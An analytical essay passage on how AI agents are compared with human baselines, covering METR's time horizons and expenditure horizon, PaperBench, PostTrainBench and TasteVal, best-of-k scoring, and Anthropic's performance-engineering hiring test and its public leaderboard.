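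METR's standard method gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure cited in the introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers. The author's conclusion that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with how METR's baseliners actually performed seems right, but this is a much weaker claim than saying it had caught up with properly motivated engineers.

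### How far the horizons move under reanalysis

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects METR's final numbers. METR's calculation treats each time as exactly known, even if it comes from two people or from a guess. The reanalysis, posted on LessWrong on 29 November, lets the times vary and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend.

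Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which would lift a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 12 hours could be about 5 or about 28. Random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, presumably because mistakes on individual tasks tend to cancel out.

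The trend is so stable because an error that doubles the length of every task also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the rate of growth the same. An error that grows with task length would distort that rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. The horizons of recent models, which depend most on the long tasks, would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart indicates. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the published data and has asked METR for more. The worry is realistic because METR matched people to tasks by expertise in the RE-Bench trials.

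The choice of tasks can affect the trend more than the human timings do. In January, METR (2026) added 73 HCAST tasks to its collection and removed 15, for a total of 228, and moved its tests to different software. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in METR's formula that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a person doubles. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to straight across most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes two minutes.

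A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they had left out of the fitting, and the curves predicted better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came mostly from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall within the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

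Their more important warning for current models is about tasks longer than METR's present limit of about 30 hours, where nobody knows whether the line stays straight. If a week-long task were hardly more difficult for AI than a day-long one, horizons could jump from a day to a week with very little real progress, and the chart would show a dramatic acceleration.

METR has found similar weaknesses itself. In March, METR (2026) reported that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. With the standard curve, a few failures on the easiest tasks flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

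METR (2026) explained in January that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time, because the formula's two parameters are too few to fit both ends of the curve separately. METR kept the simple formula partly so that people could understand it. That is a fair reason for a public chart, but a company shouldn't base a safety decision on an 80% horizon from this formula without checking the underlying success rates.

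In March, METR also recalculated its results without the tasks it has made public, about 15% of the total. The 50% horizon changed little for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell 40%, from 12 hours to about 7. It fell because the recalculation left out the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which METR considered legitimate. About five hours of the widely discussed 12-hour estimate therefore came from a few tasks whose pass marks were set from the 2024 expert trials.

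### When a task takes most of a week

METR (2026) noted in February that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By early 2026, the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved so many of the difficult tasks that METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

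The obvious remedy is to add much longer tasks, but people would have to complete them first to set the baselines. If METR wanted two baselines for each of 50 tasks that take an expert 32 hours, it would need 3,200 hours of work. At the top HCAST rate of $250 an hour, including bonuses, that would cost $800,000 if every attempt succeeded. But more than a third of the HCAST attempts did not produce a usable time, and a similar loss here would raise the total to about 5,100 hours and well over a million dollars. Failure would probably be more common on tasks that last most of a working week.

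Few good engineers can spare that week, whatever the pay. An AI company could release staff for it, but would lose a week's progress on its own models. A tester would also need new tasks within a year or so if horizons kept doubling every few months. Under these conditions, even an organisation that prefers measured times will start to estimate them.

METR already relies more on estimates than it once did. In the original study, 21 of 169 task lengths were estimates, or about 12%. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, the share has since risen to 29%. It is higher still without the 66 very short exercises, which METR's staff timed themselves and which barely affect the horizon of a modern model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench whose lengths come from human baselines, so roughly two-fifths of the remaining 162 tasks depend on estimates.

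Estimates matter most for the long tasks. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these tasks more often have guessed human times, and that there are far fewer of them. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Two months later, the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too cautious, though Cotra did not take the exact figure literally.

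Estimates of human time can be calibrated against measured times. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning, has AI models estimate how long people would need. It then calibrates those estimates and includes the remaining uncertainty in its results by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the human times at random from the calibrated range. METR could do the same for its guessed times, and its confidence intervals would then at least show that some task lengths are much less certain than others. But calibration requires measured human times, and few exist for week-long tasks. AI companies have the same problem with their internal work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts research tasks by how many hours it estimates a person would need.

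METR has also tried using money as the unit. For the NanoGPT speedrun, it calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent improves more than the person only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made noticeable gains, about 1% and 1.5%.

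Dollars have a practical advantage over hours because they include the cost of the experiments, which can be far higher than the cost of the engineer. But the comparison still relies on METR's rough estimate that people need 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. If they need only 8, each gain costs less in human labor than METR assumed, and the agents' expenditure horizons are too high. Such estimates are difficult because the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

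### METR's update of November 2026

METR's tasks have always been tidier than real work. A computer scores them, the instructions are clear, and the person or agent needs little background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each point lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, even after allowing for the length of the task. However, agents improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

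On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results for publicly available models on work that could speed up AI research. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. On tasks with a clear right answer, models were still improving exponentially.

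METR also tested judgement, with less impressive results. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the designs. The researchers did not consider any of them useful, but they rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design can pass METR's minimum standard without being one its staff would want to use.

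In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither exercise has an obvious place on a chart of hours. A person might take an afternoon to judge a set of arguments, but how long they took has little to do with how well they judged. For this kind of work, the human baseline is again a measure of quality, and it depends on whose judgement the tester trusts.

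METR's own researchers judged the design exercise. They design AI tests for a living and know exactly which ones METR needs, so they have the same advantage as the maintainers who fixed METR's code many times faster than contractors could. A good engineer from outside METR might also have trouble designing a test that its researchers would use, and a group of such engineers would be the natural human baseline for this exercise.

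Newsroom America offers a likely reason for the gap between the two kinds of task. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because the right choice may not be clear for months. The same delay makes judgement hard to test, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

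## What has to be equal for the comparison to be fair?

An engineer and an agent can attempt the same task under the same scoring rules but work under very different conditions. A tester can try to equalise clock time, attempts, money, computing power, tools or prior knowledge, but rarely all of them, because equalising one often makes another unequal. On RE-Bench, the agent's eight hours cost about a seventh as much as the expert's, so equal budgets would have given the agent about seven eight-hour attempts for each of the expert's.

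### Clock time

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent has to write all the code itself and may not look at the original authors' code. Each marking scheme, written with one of the paper's authors, gives partial credit.

The human baseline comes from eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. They made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time, and each person worked on a paper they felt confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with full results, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%.

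In the main tests, agents had at most 12 hours, while the people had 48. A longer run of 36 hours hardly helped o1, because its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people overtook o1 only after about 24 hours, so a test that ended after one working day would have shown it beating the doctoral researchers. RE-Bench had a similar crossover between 2 and 32 hours.

Starace and colleagues counted time when a participant's experiments ran unattended overnight, so 48 hours of work could involve less than 48 hours of human attention. They also compared the best of three human scores with o1's average over repeated runs.

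### Eight attempts against one

Best-of-k can change a result a great deal. If an agent has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p, the agent's chance of success on each attempt, is 20%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is then about 83% (1 − 0.8⁸). An engineer who solves the task half the time beats this agent if each has one attempt, but loses if the agent has eight. If three equally good engineers try and only the best result counts, the human side succeeds 87.5% of the time and leads again. The lead changes with the number of attempts, even though everyone's skill stays the same. If both sides instead had the same budget, at RE-Bench's prices, the agent would get seven attempts against one engineer and would win by 79% to 50%.

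The formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts if the 20% is an average over different tasks. An agent that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but eight attempts don't help it. Real agents are somewhere between this case and the one the formula assumes. On METR's tasks, as described earlier, repeated runs of the same model tend to end the same way.

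Best-of-k is legitimate when the agent can see its score as it works, because making several attempts is then just another way to use the time. On the fine-tuning script, an engineer might write eight versions, time each one and keep the fastest, and there is no reason to forbid an agent from doing the same. Joel Becker of METR points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* that a single long run on RE-Bench usually levels off, but a simple program could start a series of short attempts and submit the best.

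Scoring an agent by its best attempt is not legitimate when the tester picks that attempt using information the agent lacked, or when the attempts differ mostly because of noise. Suppose eight versions of a script are equally fast, but their measured times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of the eight measurements will, on average, make the script look about 1.4% faster than it is. METR saw this happen when it ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final code.

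A tester can prevent this by using one measurement to choose the best solution and a separate one to report its score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, lets each participant compare solutions on one set of data, then scores the chosen solution on a second set that the participant never sees. The second score retains most of any real improvement and little of any gain that came from luck.

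### Computing power

On PostTrainBench, the two sides have very different amounts of computing power. The task is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small raw model, one target test, a single high-end graphics processor and 10 hours. The target tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. In March, the best agent, which used Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models.

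The human reference is the official version of each model, post-trained by the company that made it. These versions averaged 51.1% and unsurprisingly beat the agents, since official post-training takes expert teams and thousands of processor-hours. But the companies wanted models that were good at many things, while the agent only had to raise one score, and agents did win on some narrow targets. On a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, an agent brought one of Google's small models to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version. Neither the average result nor the narrow wins came from a comparison under equal conditions.

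The comparison lacks a score for a good engineer given the same 10 hours and one processor. One attempt at each of the 28 combinations of model and test would cost about $30,000 at the $107 an hour that METR paid its RE-Bench experts. Without that score, readers know how far agents are from a finished commercial product, but not how they compare with a person doing the same job. The gap between agents and the finished product has shrunk, and on one of the four raw models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the official version.

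### Tools and a visible score

Agents use a computer through software, often called a scaffold, that passes on their commands and manages what they remember. Rank and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max with two scaffolds. It scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one, barely above the score with no training.

On PaperBench, changing the scaffold changed which model scored higher. With the basic scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. Starace and colleagues then tried a version that prevented agents from stopping early and told them to work step by step, and o1 rose to 24.4% while Claude fell to 16.1%. They suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models better. A company that tunes the scaffold for its own model and uses a standard one for everyone else can produce a lead this way without breaking any rule.

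The scoring program is also a very powerful tool. TasteVal measures how well a person or model chooses experiments. The participant describes each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent, Opus 4.8, carries it out for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much processor time the participant and the best human expert need to reach the same score. By this measure, Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient as the experts on four of the tasks. Without the scoring program or its results, its efficiency fell to 0.54 times theirs.

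With only four tasks, chance could explain the drop. The second comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts still had access to their scores. Even so, without the scoring tool, the agent went from an apparent tie with the experts to a clear loss. Researchers seldom get an exact score every few minutes, and an engineer used to working without one may see a smaller drop in performance than the agent does.

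### Prior knowledge

METR first started its speedrun agents from a November 2024 record, but the models' training data evidently included information about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and did so. METR left these runs out of its main results and started new ones from a March 2026 record, after checking that the models could not name any later records.

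People also bring prior knowledge to the task. One of the two contributors METR interviewed needed about 70 hours to set a first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process. The same contributor's most recent record took about ten minutes, though the contributor called that unusual and had also spent some 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing the speedrun. An agent could beat this contributor as a newcomer but lose to them a year later.

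Testers can narrow the gap by giving human experts time to prepare. Jaffe and Sherburn paid theirs to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before seeing the task. This seems fair, since a model has already read most of that literature in training. The reading would not make up for a model having seen the solution, so Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and keep them secret.

### How much labour should an agent get?

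Becker argues that many benchmarks make agents look weaker than they are because they allow too little labour. He considers labour adequate when an agent continues until its score stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent as much as a person would cost. PostTrainBench agents often used only two to four of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. PaperBench gave people four times as long as agents. That made sense when o1 levelled off early, but Becker expects the models of April 2026 to make much better use of the extra time.

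Becker's third example is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. In one, a model has to write a program that recognises a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise. The model submits a program up to five times, sees its accuracy after each attempt, and keeps the best result. Nobody has measured how well people do on these problems. Becker cites the benchmark's creator, who estimates that each task would take a person a few hours. That is hundreds of dollars of labour, compared with a few dollars at most for a model.

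WeirdML has since tested something close to Becker's claim, in a new version that lets agents explore the data and try out programs before submitting them. Opus 4.7 rose from 76.4% to 87.9% at about five times the cost, and GPT-5.5 rose from 84.9% to 88.3% at about twice the cost. GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 8.5 points to 0.4, effectively a tie. The agents rarely beat the best earlier score on a task, but they came close to it much more often than before. This supports Becker, although the agents received better tools as well as more labour, and the test can't separate the two effects.

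Giving an agent more time or computing doesn't help if the agent doesn't use it well. Rank and colleagues tried giving agents 20 hours, but dropped the experiment because many still stopped before the tenth hour. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents could each use up to 1,000 processor-hours to train a model. One used 19 processor-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. Across all ten, there was no sign that more computing led to better-rated models.

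The opposite worry is that a score achieved with an enormous budget is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, METR's trend partly reflects increased spending. Models would then be getting less competitive with people on price even as their time horizons grew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that costs have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that running a model on a task at its 50% horizon costs roughly 3% as much as paying a human to do it, and finds no increase in that share.

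If that figure is right, most agents are still far below Becker's limit, and benchmarks could allow much larger budgets before price became an objection. But Ord's worry still applies to best-of-k scores. A user who runs the agent in the earlier example once has a 20% chance of success, whatever its best-of-eight score, and paying for eight runs hardly helps if the user can't tell which one worked. Testers can answer both concerns by publishing scores at several budgets, so that each reader can look up the score for the budget they would use.

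### METR's expenditure horizon

To compare a person and an agent on the same scale of spending, METR plots the improvement each achieves against the money spent and looks for the point where the two curves cross. The budget at that point, where both achieve the same improvement, is called the expenditure horizon.

METR estimated from two sources that each 1% speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun took 16 human hours. The first was interviews with two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records to date. They estimated that six of these records took 142 hours in total. Together the six made training 9.8% faster, which works out to about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors', so METR scaled all of the model's estimates up by 58%. METR valued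 the time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1%.

The six records varied widely around the average. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, which is about 14 times as many hours per 1% gained.

Each of the six AI models had five days and $10,000 to improve the March 2026 record. Each had 32 graphics processors, whereas the human contributors had mostly experimented on one. Experiments used 70% to 90% of the money in most runs. METR then repeated each promising result at least 40 times to filter out lucky ones.

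Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would produce a 4% speedup. Opus 4.8 achieved 1.5% and GPT-5.5 achieved 1%, so both were well behind by the end of their budgets. Running them again would probably not have doubled the gain, because they mostly adjusted settings and would tend to find the same changes again. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting.

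METR also recalculated the two longest horizons with different prices for human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 ranks ahead. The true human cost is probably higher than METR's estimate, which leaves out the published research that contributors drew on, the time they spent discussing ideas, and the work of people who tried but never set a record. The horizons are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

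The speedup at the crossing point varies less than the dollar figure, at least if human progress costs more than METR assumed. For Opus 4.8, the crossing is at $3,300 and a 1.3% speedup if human progress costs $2,500 per 1%, and at $14,400 and a 1.4% speedup if it costs $10,000 per 1%. The speedup barely changes because the agent's curve is nearly flat by then. "About as much as a person achieves in 20 hours" is therefore a safer summary of this result than any dollar figure, though it too depends on the interviews.

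An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. On four TasteVal tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money, so the curves never crossed. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Opus 5.5 is newer than any of the six models METR tested, which, as The Decoder points out, did not include even Opus 5. The tasks also differ. TasteVal's were new, with easy improvements still to find, whereas speedrunners had been improving the NanoGPT code for almost two years.

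### When the engineer uses AI too

Human baselines measure quite different things depending on their rules for using AI. PaperBench's participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, while METR's HCAST baseliners could not use AI tools. TasteVal's experts had to work through an AI coding agent, but could not ask an AI which experiment to run.

A baseline without AI is artificial for engineers who work with it every day. They may have stopped practising the parts of the job they now delegate, and no employer would ask them to work without AI. An AI-assisted baseline is more realistic, but it partly measures the model. Suppose engineers score 0.6 alone, an agent scores 0.9 alone, and engineers using that agent score 1.0. A company could truthfully announce that its agent is 50% ahead of unaided engineers or that it is 10% behind assisted ones.

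The 1.0 is also a poor measure of the engineers' ability, since anyone who handed in the agent's work would score 0.9. If a company always tests its newest model against engineers who use that same model, the model can hardly ever score much higher than they do, however good it becomes. The same problem arises in Anthropic's hiring test, which lets candidates use AI. Testers also can't assume that using AI always improves people's results. METR notes that people working with AI have sometimes done worse than people working alone, and says that a proper experiment on teams of people and AI would be very informative but hard to organise.

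An assisted baseline also depends on how well people use the assistant. In TasteVal, an automatic check rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague for the coding agent to follow. Jaffe and Sherburn report that it rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per expert run and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten processor-hours than in the first ten, so they were evidently still learning how to write instructions for the agent. Rejections used no processor time, but an engineer with months of practice with the agent would have made better use of the day without knowing any more about machine learning.

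Giving both sides the same assistant, as TasteVal does, is the cleanest solution so far, because any difference in scores then comes from the choice of experiments. But the result applies only to that assistant. A stronger coding agent might help the experts and the models by different amounts. An AI-assisted baseline should therefore include the assistant's name and version and a record of how people used it. Otherwise, if engineers score higher next year, readers can't tell whether the engineers or their tools have improved.

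## What does it mean that a model beats a company's engineers?

The best-known claim of this kind came from Anthropic, which said in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate on a two-hour hiring test. The test is for performance engineers, who make AI training and other heavy computing run faster, so it is fairly close to real AI research work. Two months later the test's designer, Tristan Hume, published a frank account of how successive Claude models had caught up with the applicants.

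### A hiring test on a simulated chip

Hume wrote the test when Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. The company had secured a lot of new computing hardware but had too few people who could use it efficiently. Hume asked for applications on Twitter and got more promising replies than Anthropic could handle through ordinary interviews, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

Candidates receive a working but slow program for a simulated chip that resembles the specialised processors AI companies use. The chip can carry out several instructions in one clock cycle, and some instructions work on eight numbers at once, but the original starting program does one thing at a time. Candidates rewrite the program, and their score is the number of clock cycles it then takes, so lower is better. Hume avoided a problem about neural networks because most performance engineers had not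 worked on them and could learn the details on the job. Candidates had four hours, used their own editor and could use AI tools.

About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and it worked well for hiring. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, joined Anthropic, and found a way around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. Several of Anthropic's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and the company felt confident hiring them because of their scores.

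### How Claude overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole job to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the starting point of a second version of the test. According to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code, candidates now began with a program that took 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the starting program in the public release. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because applicants had trouble finding four free hours and the test was delaying hiring by weeks.

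Opus 4.5 met the pass mark for the new version in under an hour. It then stopped, having concluded that the chip's memory couldn't supply data any faster. Most people come to the same conclusion, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post from February 2026, gives the arithmetic behind it. The program follows 256 paths through a branching tree of numbers for 16 rounds, and each path needs one number from memory in every round. The chip can make two of these 4,096 fetches per cycle, so the job seems to need at least 2,048 cycles.

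A program can avoid this limit because all the paths start at the same place. In the first round they all need the same number, in the second each needs one of two, and in the third one of four. The program can fetch these few numbers once, keep them on the chip, and use spare arithmetic instructions to pick the right one for each path. More than half of the fetches are worth replacing this way. The hard part is then balancing the different kinds of instruction in every cycle so that no part of the chip is idle.

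Hume told Claude how low the cycle count could go. It thought for a while, found the trick and kept improving its program, and after two hours it had matched the best human result. Hume's results for the second version were:

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's test harness |
| 1,790 | Opus 4.5 | A casual session, roughly equal to the best human in 2 hours |
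| 1,579 | Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

The harness is software that lets a model spend much more computing on a problem. Even with it, Opus 4 ended just above 2,048 cycles, so it probably never found the trick. A single idea may explain much of the gap between the two models, although Hume had tried to design a test that didn't depend on one insight.

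### What the announcement compared

Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with job applicants, including some it later hired, whose scores date from before they worked there. It has not published scores for staff who took the test after a few years of optimising real AI chips, and it did not claim that the model was better than its engineers.

The model also had several tries, whereas a candidate gets one sitting. According to a footnote to Anthropic's announcement, the result was selected from multiple attempts. Selection is fair enough here because the simulator counts cycles exactly, but it affects how the result should be described. Opus 4.5 equalled the best candidate in the casual session Hume describes, with a valuable hint from Hume. It achieved 1,579 cycles, about 12% better than the best human's result, in the harness.

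On the other hand, the best human candidate used Claude 4 heavily, so Anthropic's human record is an AI-assisted baseline. An unaided record would probably have been easier to beat.

The two-hour limit helped the model a great deal. People typically spend the first hour understanding the problem, which leaves them one hour to optimise. According to the same footnote, the model matched the best-ever human candidate when it had no time limit. But in January Hume wrote that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with many hours of computing. Both statements can be true only if the footnote's "best-ever" means the best within the time limit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* repeated the footnote without mentioning this apparent conflict, under a heading about the model outscoring all human candidates.

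Opus 4.5 beat the record for the two-hour version of the test, which fewer than 1,000 people took. The 1,000 figure covers everyone tested since early 2024, and most of them probably took the four-hour version, since Anthropic used the two-hour one for only a few months. Hume doesn't give a separate count for the two-hour version.

### Where the open challenge stands

Anthropic retired the test and published it in January 2026 with no time limit, inviting anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in a CV. The public version starts at 147,734 cycles, according to trirpi's *anthropic performance takehome*, and its results are comparable with those in the table.

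People passed Claude's scores within weeks. In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, sambhavg (2026) reported reaching 1,218 cycles on 9 February with a fairly simple solution. According to Baidya, the programmer George Hotz reached 1,340 by adapting tinygrad, a general-purpose machine learning library, and then offered a job interview to anyone who could beat that elegantly. A former candidate wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had reached 1,112 cycles after a week of evenings, mostly by hand. The comment is anonymous and may concern an earlier version of the test, but it gives some idea of how much better people could do without the two-hour limit.

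The models have since caught up with these results. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard, and its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 from a single four-hour run. That is 27% fewer than Opus 4.5 reached after many hours in its improved harness. Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in three hours. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated work. Paradigm warns that these are single runs and that a second attempt might turn out differently.

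It's hard to say whether a person is still ahead. Hume never published the cycle count of the fastest human solution. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* said in February that fewer than 1,000 cycles was possible, months before Fable 5's run appeared on the leaderboard. Newer models may also have learned from solutions people have explained online since January.

The leaderboard can't settle the matter either, because it ranks accounts regardless of the tools their owners used. According to Paradigm's *Puzzles*, it had 650 players and 11,757 runs by October, or about 18 runs per player, and only each player's best run counts. Many entries must be partly the work of AI. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes reaching 1,474 cycles as a newcomer who didn't understand the code at first and used chatbots as teachers. Tejo only tried because the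 notes with the code implied that AI could solve the problem. Everybody who attempts the test now knows from the start that the apparent limit of 2,048 cycles isn't real, which Opus 4.5 had to learn from Hume.

### Tests for people and tests for models

Anthropic's test involves speeding up programs for a chip that doesn't exist, so the company has no use for the programs themselves. It uses the test because, in people, a good score tends to go with other abilities that are harder to measure. An engineer who can restructure an unfamiliar program in two hours has usually spent years working on real systems, and in that time has also learned to find obscure bugs, check results and recognise when a problem isn't worth solving.

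Suppose that among applicants the correlation between test scores and later job performance is 0.5. Applicants who score two standard deviations above the average (better than about 98% of applicants) will, on average, be one standard deviation above the average at the job. An employer can estimate this relationship from the people it hires. But people's skills develop together, whereas a model's training can produce the tested skill without the rest, so there is no reason to expect the relationship to hold for a model. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) cautioned more generally, when the model came out, against judging language models by tests designed for humans.

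When Hume tried to write a replacement test, he took a difficult optimisation from his own work at Anthropic, rearranging data on a chip without congesting its memory, and turned it into a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 first found a shortcut he hadn't thought of. After he blocked it, the model failed until he gave it a larger thinking budget. Hume had worked out the solution from first principles, but engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with the same problem, so Claude had probably seen plenty of discussion of it in training. A candidate who solved the puzzle in two hours would have shown a talent for reasoning about new problems. Claude's solution is weaker evidence of that talent because it may have come from what the model had already learned about the problem.

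### OpenAI's interview questions

OpenAI tested models on its own hiring questions well before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document released with that model, describes 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions from the company's interviews for research engineers. OpenAI used them to test basic machine learning skill, in the part of its safety assessment on autonomous models.

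The scores were high from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports 95% on the coding interview and 61% on the multiple-choice questions. But the coding score counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, so a model that solves each problem in only 3% of its attempts would score about 95%. For o1, OpenAI allowed 128 attempts. It argued that the interview problems come with tests, so a model can check all its answers and submit one that passes. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but human candidates don't get 128 attempts at an interview problem.

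Soon the models no longer needed the extra attempts. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported a score of 92% on the coding problems with a single attempt. In April, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported near-perfect scores and concluded, "It seems this evaluation is saturated." By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it had dropped the questions from its list of tests.

OpenAI described these results as measuring whether models could pass its interviews, but did not publish a pass mark or candidates' scores alongside them. Readers could see that models were improving, but not how they compared with the people OpenAI hires. Some of the questions may also have leaked online, as OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* acknowledges. The system cards also repeatedly warn that the questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes a month to more than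 a year.

The same documents show that interview scores poorly predicted models' other results. GPT-4o, which scored 95% on the interview questions, failed all ten of its trials on a selection of METR's machine learning engineering tasks. OpenAI also tested whether models could reproduce pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that its employees had made. o3-mini, which scored 92% on the interview questions, reproduced none. OpenAI suspects that the model was confused about how to use its tools, because it kept trying to call a nonexistent command-line tool despite repeated corrections from the test software.

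It is hard to imagine a person with this combination of results. Anyone who can solve nine out of ten coding interview problems can also find out within a few minutes which tools are on the computer, so interviewers don't test for that. Three months later, o3 reproduced 44% of the pull requests, but interview scores could hardly have shown the improvement because they were already close to the maximum.

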